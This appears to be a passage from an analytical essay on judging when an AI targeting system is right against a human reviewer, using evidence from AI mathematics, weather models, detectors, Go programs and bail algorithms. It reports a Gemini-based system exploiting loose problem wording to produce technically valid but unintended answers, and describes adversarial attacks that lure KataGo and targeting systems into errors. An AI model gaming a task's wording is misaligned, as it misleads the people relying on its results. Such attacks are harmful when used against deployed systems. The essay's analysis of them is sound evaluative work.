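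A strike can also destroy the evidence an audit needs. If officers hold fire, someone can follow the vehicle and see who gets out, but after a strike the bodies may be unrecognisable or lie where no investigator can go. Suppose the 40 cases are only those in which the auditors could identify the occupants, and that there were 20 more strikes after which nobody could. The true share of correct outputs could then be anywhere from 32/60 to 52/60, or 53 to 87 per cent. A unit that counts unidentified dead as fighters will report 87 per cent, whoever they were. It is more honest to record these cases as unknown and report the whole range.

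A long record can lose its value when the model changes, since the new version may have different weaknesses. The officer could keep the old cases as a weak guide, but he shouldn't combine them with the new ones. Better still, the supplier could run the new version on the stored inputs of the old surprises, where the truth is already known, to see which errors are gone. The rerun also has to include a sample of vehicles where the old version agreed with the reviewer, because the new version may produce surprises there.

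The last difficulty is deciding which past cases resemble the present one. Suppose a system was right in 180 of 200 surprises on open roads and in 10 of 20 in villages. The pooled figure is 86 per cent, but an officer looking at a village should start from 50. That estimate is less certain because it rests on only 20 cases, which give an interval from 30 to 70 per cent. No formula determines how narrow the class should be. It is reasonable to separate cases only on features that someone had a reason to think important before seeing the results, because a search through enough subgroups will always find one in which the system did very well or very badly. The reviewer's skill is one such feature. The system is right in a larger share of its disagreements with weak reviewers than with strong ones, so a record compiled by trainees will overstate how often it is right when it disagrees with an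 expert.

### Mathematics, where surprises get checked

People have checked surprising AI outputs most thoroughly in mathematics. A claim to have solved a problem that experts couldn't solve is surprising almost by definition, and other mathematicians can check the proof whether or not anyone has acted on it. Many of the checks concern problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. He posed over a thousand, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester lists them on a website, marking each as open or solved.

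A record of a system's past surprises must state exactly what each output claimed, as an early miscount shows. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Bloom replied that "open" on his site meant only that he knew of no solution. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke list ten such problems whose solutions were already in print. GPT-5's outputs were useful and correct as literature search results, but they would have been errors in a record of new proofs.

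The most informative grading comes from *Semi-autonomous mathematics discovery with Gemini* (2026), in which Tony Feng and colleagues ran a system built on Google's Gemini model on 700 problems that Bloom's site listed as open. The system first discarded the attempts that it judged to be wrong itself. Mathematicians then graded the remaining candidate solutions, and reached a clear verdict on 200:

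| Verdict | Candidates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally wrong | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically right, but not an answer to the intended question | 50 | 25% |
| Right as intended | 13 | 6.5% |

In the middle group, the system had typically exploited loose wording that made the problem easy. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, reports that of the thirteen problems answered as intended, five had apparently new solutions and eight already had solutions in the literature. The share of surprises that were correct is therefore 31.5 per cent if "correct" means valid, 6.5 per cent if it means answering the problem as intended, and 2.5 per cent if it means new. The officer also has to choose what counts as correct, because a system may be right that a phone in the vehicle belongs to a fighter when the officer needs to know whether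 the fighter is carrying it.

Software can do part of the checking by verifying every step of a proof that a mathematician writes in the programming language Lean. Jiang and colleagues stress that the software verifies only the statement it receives, and that someone still has to confirm it is the one the mathematician meant.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) used Lean to count both successes and failures. It cites the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that in this field "Successes are announced and failures are not." Before any testing, Bloom selected 68 open conjectures he thought important and difficult. Five AI models then had one attempt at each conjecture, limited to $300 and 72 hours, to prove or disprove it in Lean. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two (3 per cent), and the other four models resolved none. Astra also disproved a conjecture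 Erdős made in 1931, but this cost $405, so it didn't count.

Further attempts with Astra used larger budgets and varying set-ups. Across all attempts, it resolved five of the 68 conjectures, at a total cost of more than $220,000. At least 172 completed attempts at the others failed. Someone who heard only about the five successes could easily think Astra solves problems far more reliably than it does.

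No successes in 68 attempts is compatible, by the rule of three, with a success rate of up to 4.4 per cent, which is higher than Astra's 3 per cent, so the weaker models might be just as good on these totals alone. The repeated attempts are better evidence that Astra is stronger. It resolved one of its two conjectures in all six attempts and the other in all four, always for less than $300. By the rule of succession, its chance of failing on a new attempt is 1/8 for the first and 1/6 for the second, so a model as good as Astra on both would have only about a 2 per cent chance of failing both.

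The 3 per cent is a share of attempts, whereas a record of surprises is a share of the outputs that reach the reviewer. In *FrontierMath Erdős* the software rejected everything that wasn't a valid proof, so every claim that got through was correct. In the Gemini study, the system answered a similar share of the problems as intended, about 2 per cent, though Bloom's 68 problems were much harder than the average one on his site. But 93.5 per cent of the graded claims in the Gemini study did not answer the problem as intended. How far a reviewer can trust a surprising claim therefore depends heavily on the checks it passed before reaching him.

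### The manuscripts of October 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, from an unreleased model. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. Giving the total is better than announcing only successes, but outsiders still can't calculate a success rate because they don't know how many of the other attempts failed and how many succeeded on minor questions. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has asked OpenAI to publish the problems the model could not solve, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

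Within a day OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts, or 0.4 per cent, and revised fourteen. The true error rate could be higher, because many of the results had not been fully checked. A company representative said that about half came out without full verification, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Infobae reported that by late November about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof. The rest probably have a higher error rate than the full set, because a proof with a real error can't pass Lean and so stays in the unverified group. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

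The three withdrawals also came from a single mistake. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that a wrong sign invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others had taken from it. For estimating an error rate, the withdrawals are closer to one failure than three, and the 372 groups are a better count of independent cases than the 722 manuscripts.

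There have been few outside checks. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his field, number theory, and found seven relevant, one of which had a Lean proof. In the most detailed check, reported by Liu, OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints that claimed progress on central problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions still held after revision.

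None of the eleven was correct by a strict standard, but all were correct by the standard that matters to most readers. By the rule of three, eleven successes in a row are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 27 per cent. That limit assumes a random sample, but these eleven concerned famous problems, on which OpenAI had most reason to be careful. Liu also has an interest in the tool's success.

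The officer can't use any of these rates as a starting probability for his vehicle. Even within mathematics, the rates vary enormously depending on which problems people chose and how they filtered the answers. A mathematical claim also comes with an argument that others can inspect for years, and its truth doesn't change in that time. A targeting output may come with no argument at all, about a vehicle that will be gone in ten minutes. The enemy may also have studied the system and deliberately caused it to err. Finally, the mathematicians could tolerate 137 wrong answers among 200 because they lost only time.

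## Checking whether the input lies inside the validated envelope

The officer's record of surprising outputs, 32 correct out of 40, comes entirely from inside the validated envelope. He can use that 0.80 rate unadjusted only if the vehicle on his screen is inside the envelope too. Sometimes he can see that it isn't, for instance if it is snowing and nobody has tested the system in snow. More often he can't tell, and has to estimate the chance that the vehicle is inside.

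### How testing sets the envelope

Testers first list the conditions that could affect the system's performance. For targeting support, these include the sensor, the terrain, the weather, the types of target and the enemy's behaviour, such as driving in convoys or mixing with civilian traffic. The testers run the system under different combinations of these conditions, on cases where they know the truth, and compare its error rate with a standard they set beforehand. The envelope consists of the combinations in which the system met the standard. A combination that nobody tested is outside it, even if the system would have done well there.

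Testers can't try every combination of conditions. Three sensors, four kinds of terrain, four kinds of weather, five target types and three patterns of enemy behaviour make 720 combinations. By the rule of three, showing an error rate below 5 per cent in each combination takes 60 cases without an error, so a full programme would need 43,200 cases. In practice, testers try some combinations and assume that the system behaves similarly in the ones between. But a system that passed in villages by day and in deserts at night may still do badly in villages at night.

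Conditions also change after the tests, especially the enemy's behaviour. Fighters who notice that drones hit pickup trucks will switch to taxis. The Patriot batteries of 2003 likewise operated in conditions their designers had not planned for.

Published figures for the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the US military, suggest how much conditions can matter. Maven combines satellite images, drone video and other data, and classifies possible targets. According to Military Times, Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 put its accuracy at identifying objects at roughly 60 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures don't show how accurate Maven is now, but an analyst who knew only the overall figure at the time would have thought it at least twice as accurate in fog as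 it was.

If Maven's errors were independent of the analysts', the formula for disagreements also implies that it was right in at most 22 per cent of the cases where it contradicted an analyst. (It is an upper limit because, with more than two possible labels, they can disagree and both be wrong.)

Ihor Matviyuk, who directs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets his drones face because the enemy camouflages them. He considers it effective in large offensives, where targets are in the open, so the same software would perform very differently in the two settings.

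### What a surprise implies about the input

Every surprising output comes from an input that is either inside the envelope or outside it. The surprises that are both inside and correct make up a fraction of all surprises equal to the share that are inside times the record inside. The same holds for outside, and adding the two gives

P(right given surprise) = P(inside given surprise) × record inside + P(outside given surprise) × record outside

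Suppose the officer's unit has compared a sample of recent inputs with the test reports and found that 90 per cent were inside the envelope. The system's output surprises reviewers on 2 per cent of inputs inside the envelope and 20 per cent of those outside it. These surprising outputs are correct 80 per cent of the time for inputs inside the envelope and 20 per cent of the time for those outside.

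It is tempting to calculate 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, which is 0.74. That would be the answer if surprises were equally common inside and outside. They aren't, as the counts for 100,000 inputs show:

| | Inputs | Surprises | Surprises that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside | 90,000 | 1,800 | 1,440 |
| Outside | 10,000 | 2,000 | 400 |
| Total | 100,000 | 3,800 | 1,840 |

Only 1,800 of the 3,800 surprises come from inside the envelope, so P(inside given surprise) is 0.47. In odds form, the prior odds of being inside are 9 to 1, and a surprise is a tenth as probable inside as outside, so the posterior odds are 0.9 to 1. The officer thought the system was probably right, but it is right in only 1,840 of the 3,800 surprises, so P(right given surprise) is 0.48, slightly less than even.

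A surprising output is evidence that the input lies outside the envelope, because the system makes more errors there and the reviewer catches many of them. Out of every 100 inputs inside the envelope, the system contradicts the reviewer and is right 1.6 times, and contradicts him and is wrong 0.4 times. Outside, the figures are 4 and 16, so most of the extra surprises are the system's mistakes. The pattern could reverse if the inputs were unfamiliar to the reviewer but not to the system. For example, an analyst who had only worked with daylight video might be reviewing infrared images, on which the system had done well in tests. His surprises would then occur mostly inside the envelope.

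This doesn't count the surprise twice, because the record of 0.80 applies only to inputs inside the validated envelope, and the surprise is separate evidence about whether this input is inside it.

How much the correction matters depends on how often the system receives inputs outside the validated envelope. If only 1 per cent of inputs were outside, P(right given surprise) would be 0.74 after all. The system's accuracy outside the envelope is harder to estimate, because people rarely test or audit a system thoroughly in conditions for which they have not cleared it. If the officer allowed for any accuracy there from 0 to 100 per cent, P(right given surprise) could be anywhere from 0.38 to 0.91.

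### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Weather research offers some of the best evidence on how a system performs outside familiar conditions, because researchers can withhold a class of events from a model's training and then test the model on real events of that class. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test of FourCastNet, an AI model that learns to forecast from past weather. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but too rare to appear in the record.

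They trained one version of the model on all the data from 1979 to 2015. For a second version, they removed every sample in which air pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which excluded nearly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 to 5, the strongest on the five-point scale. For a control version, they removed the same amount of data at random but kept the strong storms. They trained each version five times and tested it on all 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

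The full and control versions forecast the growth of these storms fairly well, but made them somewhat too weak. The version trained without strong storms rarely forecast pressures below 980 hectopascals, although a Category 5 storm is below about 970. When a forecast began with a storm stronger than any in its training data, this version predicted that the storm would weaken. It forecast Hurricane Lee in 2023 as a moderate Category 3 storm, and nothing in the output indicated a problem.

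This version was about as accurate as the other two on ordinary weather and weaker storms, and it predicted the tracks of the Category 5 storms about as well as the full version did. Someone who checked only its general accuracy, or only its tracks, would have had no reason to doubt its forecasts of the Category 5 storms' strength.

The training data did contain pressures below 988 hectopascals, in storms outside the tropics. These didn't help, apparently because such storms draw their energy from a different process and have different winds at the same pressure. An envelope defined as a range of pressures would therefore have included inputs on which the model failed badly. When Sun and colleagues instead removed strong storms from a single ocean basin, the model could partly make up for them from storms elsewhere. Without strong storms from the Western Pacific, it still forecast 3 of the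 13 test storms there about as well as the full version. How well a model does outside its envelope therefore seems to depend on whether the unfamiliar case works the same way as the familiar ones, which a reviewer may be unable to judge.

Despite these results, AI models now forecast severe hurricanes very well. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind model whose average error in a storm's position five days ahead was 230 kilometres. The average error was 370 kilometres for the European weather centre's physics-based ensemble, a set of simulations from slightly different starting points. The DeepMind model's three-day forecasts of wind strength were 3.75 knots more accurate than those of a specialised American hurricane model.

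The US National Hurricane Center first used AI models in its operations in 2025, when the Atlantic had three Category 5 hurricanes. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, found that DeepMind's model slightly beat the Center's official Atlantic track forecasts from 12 to 72 hours ahead and was about as good on intensity at most ranges. Cangialosi and Martinez also co-authored the DeepMind paper, so the report is not a fully independent check, although it scores all models against the same observed storms. *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), from the Florida television station Local 10, reports that the model was again the most accurate on tracks up to early September 2026.

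The two sets of results are compatible. Alet and colleagues trained their model on a database of nearly 5,000 past cyclones as well as on general weather data, and they partly credit the cyclone data for its success. Category 5 storms are rare, but the training data included them. Similarly, an unusual vehicle may still be inside the envelope, so the officer has to ask whether the testers included vehicles like it.

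A good record on one task is also weak evidence of skill on another. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reports that the European centre's AI model predicted hurricane tracks better than its physics-based model in 2025 but had essentially no skill on intensity. (By Cangialosi and colleagues' figures, the physics-based model had little or no skill on intensity either, so the weakness was not unique to AI.) Skill can also vary within a task. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather, an AI model from China, predicted tracks better overall than physics-based models from 2020 to 2024 but did worse on the rare storms that turned suddenly.

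### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

The officer can't always tell whether an input is unfamiliar, so the supplier may add software that tries to detect unfamiliar inputs. Most such detectors use the classifier's internal workings. A neural network that classifies images first converts each image into a long list of numbers, called features, and then converts the features into a score for each possible label.

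One kind of detector records where the features of the training images lie, usually in one cluster per label, and flags a new image if its features are far from the nearest cluster. The usual measure, the Mahalanobis distance, accounts for clusters being wider in some directions than in others. Another kind uses the label scores. It converts them with a formula called softmax into probabilities that add up to 1, and flags the image if the highest probability is low. A variant, the energy score, combines the raw scores without converting them to probabilities.

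Suppose the officer's system has a detector that flags 80 per cent of outside inputs and 10 per cent of inside ones, and that these rates also hold for surprises. The 3,800 surprises then divide as follows:

| | From inside | From outside | Total | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 1,600 | 1,780 | 464 | 26% |
| Not flagged | 1,620 | 400 | 2,020 | 1,376 | 68% |

If the detector flags the officer's vehicle, the probability that the system is right falls from 0.48 to 0.26, and if it doesn't, the probability rises to 0.68. No detector of this kind could raise it above 0.80, because that is the system's record on inputs inside the envelope. Without a flag, his estimate also depends less on the system's uncertain record outside the envelope. Whatever that record is, from 0 to 100 per cent, the probability now lies between 0.64 and 0.84.

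It is doubtful that real detectors achieve such rates. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a small image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance rated a dog as more unfamiliar than an image from the trained classes only 53.7 per cent of the time, where chance would give 50 per cent. The classifier could separate cats from trucks without learning features that separate cats from dogs, so the dogs largely overlapped with the cats in its feature space.

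Li and colleagues also checked larger models trained on images from a thousand categories. They used labelled examples of familiar and unfamiliar images, which a real detector would not have, to train a separate program to tell the two apart by their features. It still couldn't separate them cleanly on difficult sets, so no detector using those features could have.

Selecting only the most relevant features raised the distance detector's score by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, the relevant features differed between kinds of unfamiliar image, and a selection that helped with one kind made the detector worse on others. If a supplier says that a detector catches 80 per cent of unfamiliar inputs, that figure applies only to the kinds the supplier tested.

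Detectors based on label scores also wrongly flag ambiguous images of a familiar kind, and they miss completely unfamiliar images that happen to have the features that distinguish one label from another. Li and colleagues describe a classifier for cats and dogs that confidently labels an aeroplane. They examined several popular remedies, including larger models, groups of models that vote, and training on examples of outliers, and concluded that none removes the underlying fault.

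They grant that these detectors sometimes get reasonable results on standard tests. Their criticism also matters less to the officer than it may seem, because he wants to know whether the output is correct, and an ambiguous image is a reason for doubt wherever it comes from. His unit could measure how often the detector flags surprises that later prove right and how often it flags those that prove wrong. In the example, it flags 25 per cent of the right ones and 67 per cent of the wrong ones, and Bayes' rule again gives 0.26 and 0.68, without reference to the envelope.

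The unit would have to measure the rates on surprises, because a detector may do worse on them than on inputs in general. An unfamiliar vehicle is most likely to surprise the reviewer when the system classifies it confidently, and a detector based on label scores misses those cases. If the detector flagged only 40 per cent of the surprises from outside the envelope, the absence of a flag would leave the probability at 0.54 instead of 0.68.

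### Stated confidence when conditions change

Many systems also attach a confidence score to each output. Military Times reports that an experimental US Air Force targeting system in 2021 was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions, while its confidence score was 90 per cent, according to Major General Daniel Simpson, who blamed the training data. A reviewer who trusted that score would have put the odds that an output was right at 9 to 1 when they were about 1 to 3, an overestimate by a factor of about 27.

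We should expect such errors, given how a classifier produces its confidence. Softmax divides 100 per cent among the classifier's labels. If the only labels are "military" and "civilian", the full 100 per cent is split between them even when the picture shows a rock. Developers can adjust the figures to match the results on test cases, but there is no reason to expect the adjustment to hold for cases unlike the tests. The reviewer needs the stated confidence most when he disagrees with the system, and in the running example more than half of those disagreements come from conditions in which nobody has checked it.

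A probability can still be reliable for rare events if developers train the model to give good probabilities and someone has checked them on such events. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) examined forecasts of extreme heat over land in 2022, counting a temperature as a record if it exceeded the highest value from 1979 to 2017 for the same place, month and hour. For forecasts three days ahead, records occurred about 0.97 times as often as Google's WeatherNext 2 had predicted, and 1.48 times as often as the European centre's raw physics-based ensemble had predicted. Depending on how far ahead the forecast was, 39 to 45 per cent of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for WeatherNext 2.

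Wessel and colleagues dispute an earlier study by Zhang and others, which found that AI models underestimate record-breaking weather more than physics-based models do. Zhang's team mostly tested AI models that give a single forecast and are trained to minimise the average squared error. Such a model does best by forecasting the mean of the possible outcomes, which is milder than the extremes. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes? (2026)* also examines the difficulty of comparing the two kinds of model fairly, and notes that some other studies found AI slightly better on extreme heat and wind. When *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events (2026)* scored single-valued forecasts by the information they contain, AI models did better in most settings, including at record thresholds.

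The objection to Zhang's comparison seems sound, but the heat results don't show that confidence is generally safe outside the envelope. A record temperature for London in July may be ordinary for Madrid, so a global model's training data probably includes similar weather. The Category 5 storms in Sun and colleagues' experiment had no such counterpart in the training data.

Recent models also have some trouble with hurricanes. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested AI ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones. DeepMind's FGN predicted the distribution of likely positions better than the European centre's ensemble for about 90 per cent of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could score. But it tended to underestimate the strongest winds for the first several days, and its forecast spread was not properly calibrated. Alet and colleagues report much better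 calibration for the version they trained on cyclone data, though it was still slightly overconfident about the strongest winds.

The officer should therefore ask the supplier for results in conditions like the present ones. If there are none, a stated confidence of 95 per cent is very weak evidence that the output is correct.

### When an opponent chooses the input

An enemy, unlike a storm, may study a model and act to defeat it, in which case the unfamiliar inputs are deliberate. The clearest experiments on this used the Go program KataGo, whose analysis supports AlphaGo's move 37.

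Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to play against a fixed copy of KataGo, learning only from the program's own moves. The program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo playing well above the level of the best humans, although its training used less than 14 per cent as much computing power as KataGo's. It is a poor Go player, and amateurs beat it. It wins by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounding and capturing the ring, which KataGo fails to defend.

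Even when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move, the attacker won 72 per cent of the games. Human experts learned the attack and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and positions with ring-shaped groups presumably seldom arose in those games. Move 37 was played in a game between two strong players, and KataGo has an excellent record of evaluating such games. But when the position includes a ring-shaped group, a reviewer of modest strength may be right and KataGo wrong.

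Developers have since tried to repair the weakness. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, each against attackers that they trained afresh:

| Defence | Effect on known attacks | New attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adding examples of the attack to KataGo's training | The original attacker no longer won | After further training, it won 92% of games |
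| Nine rounds of training attacker and defender in turn | The defender lost only a few per cent of games to earlier attackers | A new attacker won 81%, with less than 5% of the defender's computing |
| Replacing the type of neural network | The ring attack still worked | – |

After the nine rounds, the defences made attacks harder to find when the defender calculated further ahead, and the last attacker won only 42 per cent of games when the defender examined 65,536 positions per move. But KataGo's makers knew exactly what the problem was, could generate as many examples as they liked, and were working with fixed rules and a small board. Tseng and colleagues note that people can easily learn to defend against the attack. They also found a completely different attack, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason, so fixing one weakness had not shown that there were no others.

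A capable enemy makes every number in the officer's mixture less stable. Suppose the enemy learns what confuses the system and raises the share of inputs outside the envelope from 10 to 30 per cent. If nothing else changes, the probability that a surprising output is right drops from 0.48 to 0.31. When the detector raises no flag, it drops from 0.68 to 0.51. The other numbers will probably change too, because the enemy will look for inputs that cause errors without triggering the detector. For example, a fighter might leave his phone in a civilian taxi to provoke a strike that turns the local population against the officer's side. The testers included this kind of road, weather, taxi and signal, but not this behaviour by the enemy.

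The unit may notice such a change without establishing the truth about any vehicle. When 10 per cent of inputs are outside the envelope, the system surprises its reviewers 3.8 per cent of the time. When 30 per cent are outside, the figure is 7.4 per cent. If the rate of surprises doubles within a week, the officer should stop assuming that 90 per cent of inputs are inside until someone has found out why. This check would miss an enemy who saves the trick for a single occasion.

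## Adding the reviewer's knowledge and other evidence

The detector hasn't flagged the officer's vehicle, so the probability that the system is right is 0.68. The vehicle still looks civilian to him, but he can't count that again because the record of surprises already includes the disagreement.

Only evidence that distinguishes this case from the earlier surprises may raise or lower the figure. Suppose the system matched a radio signal to the vehicle. If past surprises included such a match equally often when the system was right and when it was wrong, the match does not change the 0.68.

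How sure the officer is can count as evidence if the unit has recorded how sure past reviewers were. Suppose the reviewers in the 40 audited cases noted this before they saw the output, and were "very sure" in 8 of the 32 cases where the system proved right and in 4 of the 8 where it proved wrong. The likelihood ratio for a very sure reviewer is then 25%/50%, or 1/2, which would lower the probability that the system is right from 0.68 to 0.52. This ratio is rough because it is based on only 12 "very sure" cases. The officer is about as sure as reviewers usually are, so the probability stays at 0.68.

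The system's confidence score can count in the same way if it tends to be higher when the system is right. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call this property metacognitive sensitivity and measure it as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Sensitivity can matter more than accuracy. Suppose a person is right 70 per cent of the time on his own, and always picks whichever answer, his or the AI's, is more likely to be correct. By their formula, an AI that is 75 per cent accurate with a sensitivity of 58 per cent raises his accuracy to 76 per cent. An AI that is only 70 per cent accurate but has a sensitivity of 86 per cent raises it to 82 per cent.

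The formula assumes that the person's errors are independent of the AI's. In an experiment, 110 people had to say which colour was most common among moving dots, and more sensitive scores improved their answers. But the officer should check that he hasn't already used the score, because if the detector works from the same label scores, the absence of a flag already reflects them.

### Broken legs

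Sometimes the reviewer knows a fact that the system never received. The standard example comes from the American psychologist Paul Meehl, whose book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) compared experts' judgement with formulas. A formula gives a 90 per cent chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but his doctor then mentions that he has just broken his leg. A sensible reviewer would set the estimate aside, however good the formula's record, because that record comes from people who could walk.

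The officer's equivalent might be a call from soldiers at a checkpoint who say they searched this vehicle five minutes ago and found a family and no weapons. Soldiers would report that for perhaps 90 per cent of civilian vehicles, but for only 1 per cent of vehicles carrying fighters, through mistakes such as confusing two similar cars. The likelihood ratio is then 1/90, and the probability that the system is right falls from 0.68 to about 0.02.

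In a 1957 article, Meehl asked when we should use our heads instead of the formula. He answered that we should do so very seldom, unless the case is as clear as a broken leg.

The officer can check whether he has a broken leg or only a feeling. A broken leg is a fact he can state in a sentence and that someone who doesn't know the system's recommendation can confirm. He can also say why the system lacks it, in this case because nobody enters checkpoint reports into the software. Most importantly, the fact would be very unusual if the output were correct. "It doesn't drive like a military vehicle" fails these tests because the driving is on the video the system analysed, and fighters often drive like everybody else.

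Such a feeling may still reflect real skill, but the unit can find out only if reviewers write their feelings down and someone audits them along with the outputs. Until then, the officer should treat the feeling as part of the ordinary disagreement already in the record.

### An independent source and a copy

The officer does have one more source, a magnetic sensor beside the road that responds to large amounts of loose metal, such as weapons. The targeting system doesn't receive its signal. Among surprising outputs, it responds to 60 per cent of the vehicles that prove military and 15 per cent of those that prove civilian, a likelihood ratio of 4. (Whether such a reading is worth waiting for is a separate question.) The 2,020 surprises without a flag then divide as follows:

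| | Sensor responds | Sensor doesn't respond | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System right | 826 | 550 | 1,376 |
| System wrong | 97 | 547 | 644 |
| Total | 923 | 1,097 | 2,020 |

The sensor has responded to this vehicle, so the probability that the system is right rises from 0.68 to 826/923, or about 0.9. The result lies between 0.88 and 0.95 whatever the system's record outside the envelope, from 0 to 100 per cent. If the sensor hadn't responded, the probability would have fallen to 0.50. An officer who mentions the sensor only when it supports the system will therefore be too confident on average.

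As with the detector, the relevant rate is the one among surprises. If the system's typical error is to mistake a pickup truck full of tools for a military vehicle, the sensor will respond to many of the same trucks. If the sensor responded to 40 per cent of the civilian vehicles that the system mistakes for military ones, the likelihood ratio would be only 1.5 and the probability 0.76.

Now an analyst at headquarters reports that her software has also found loose metal in the vehicle. If she had her own sensor of the same quality, with independent errors, the odds would rise by another factor of 4. But her software reads the signal from the same roadside sensor. Suppose it copies the first reading some of the time and otherwise makes a fresh, independent one:

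| How often the second report is a copy | Its likelihood ratio | Probability that the system is right |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 4 | 0.97 |
| Half the time | 1.4 | 0.92 |
| Nine times in ten | 1.05 | 0.90 |
| Always | 1 | 0.90 |

An officer who mistakes a pure copy for an independent report will think the chance of error is below 3 per cent when it is above 10.

Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its effect with a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70 per cent of cases and wrongly flag 1 per cent of healthy people. A person flagged once has a 6.5 per cent chance of having the disease, and a person flagged by both has an 83 per cent chance if the two flags are independent. If the AI only summarises the X-ray that the doctor has already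 read, the second flag adds very little.

They also work out how correlation neglect affects a person who uses AI advice. In their model, the person and the AI each estimate an unknown number by averaging some of the clues in a common pool. The overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The person treats the AI's estimate as if all its clues were new, and so counts the shared ones twice.

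The model measures how informative a source is by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its error. Suppose the person's clues and her prior knowledge each have a precision of 1, and the AI has a precision of 0.5. Without the AI, her expected squared error is 0.50. At an overlap of 80 per cent, perfect use of the AI would reduce this to 0.49. If she ignores the overlap, she believes her expected error is 0.40, but it is actually 0.53, which is worse than without the AI. At an overlap of 40 per cent, the same mistake gives an expected error of 0.46, which is still better than without the AI.

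In the model, AI advice helps such a person whenever less than half of its clues are shared. With more overlap, it helps only if the AI is precise enough. Amin and colleagues also conclude that a sufficiently good AI will eventually do better alone than with her. That conclusion assumes she never learns to allow for the overlap, because in the same model a person who allows for it always adds something. The paper is theoretical, so it can't show how often real reviewers make the mistake.

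The same caution applies to evidence against the system. If three colleagues watch the same video the officer watched and agree that the vehicle looks civilian, their agreement adds little to the evidence he already had.

### How overrides have turned out

It is hard to measure whether reviewers' extra knowledge improves their overrides, because an override can hide the outcome. If a judge detains a defendant whom an algorithm recommended releasing, nobody learns what he would have done if released. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, addressed this problem for bail hearings in a large mid-Atlantic US city. Judges there see an algorithm's estimate of the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new offence, with a recommendation to release or detain. Cases reach the judges almost at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar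 defendants. The researchers could therefore estimate how defendants detained by strict judges would have behaved from the behaviour of those released by lenient judges.

They then compared each judge's results with what the algorithm would have achieved at the same release rate. This separates a judge's accuracy from her caution. A judge who detains more people only because she is more cautious will match the algorithm in this comparison, and she will do worse only if she detains the wrong people.

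On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent of judges chose their overrides no better than at random.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar in the data. They apparently differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey about when to require money bail, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk people after hearing the case of an unrelated defendant accused of serious violence while on release. The researchers call this part of their evidence suggestive. It fits Meehl's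 warning, since most of these judges seem to have acted on facts unlike the broken leg in his example.

More pressure on judges doesn't seem to help. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before a vote, judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little.

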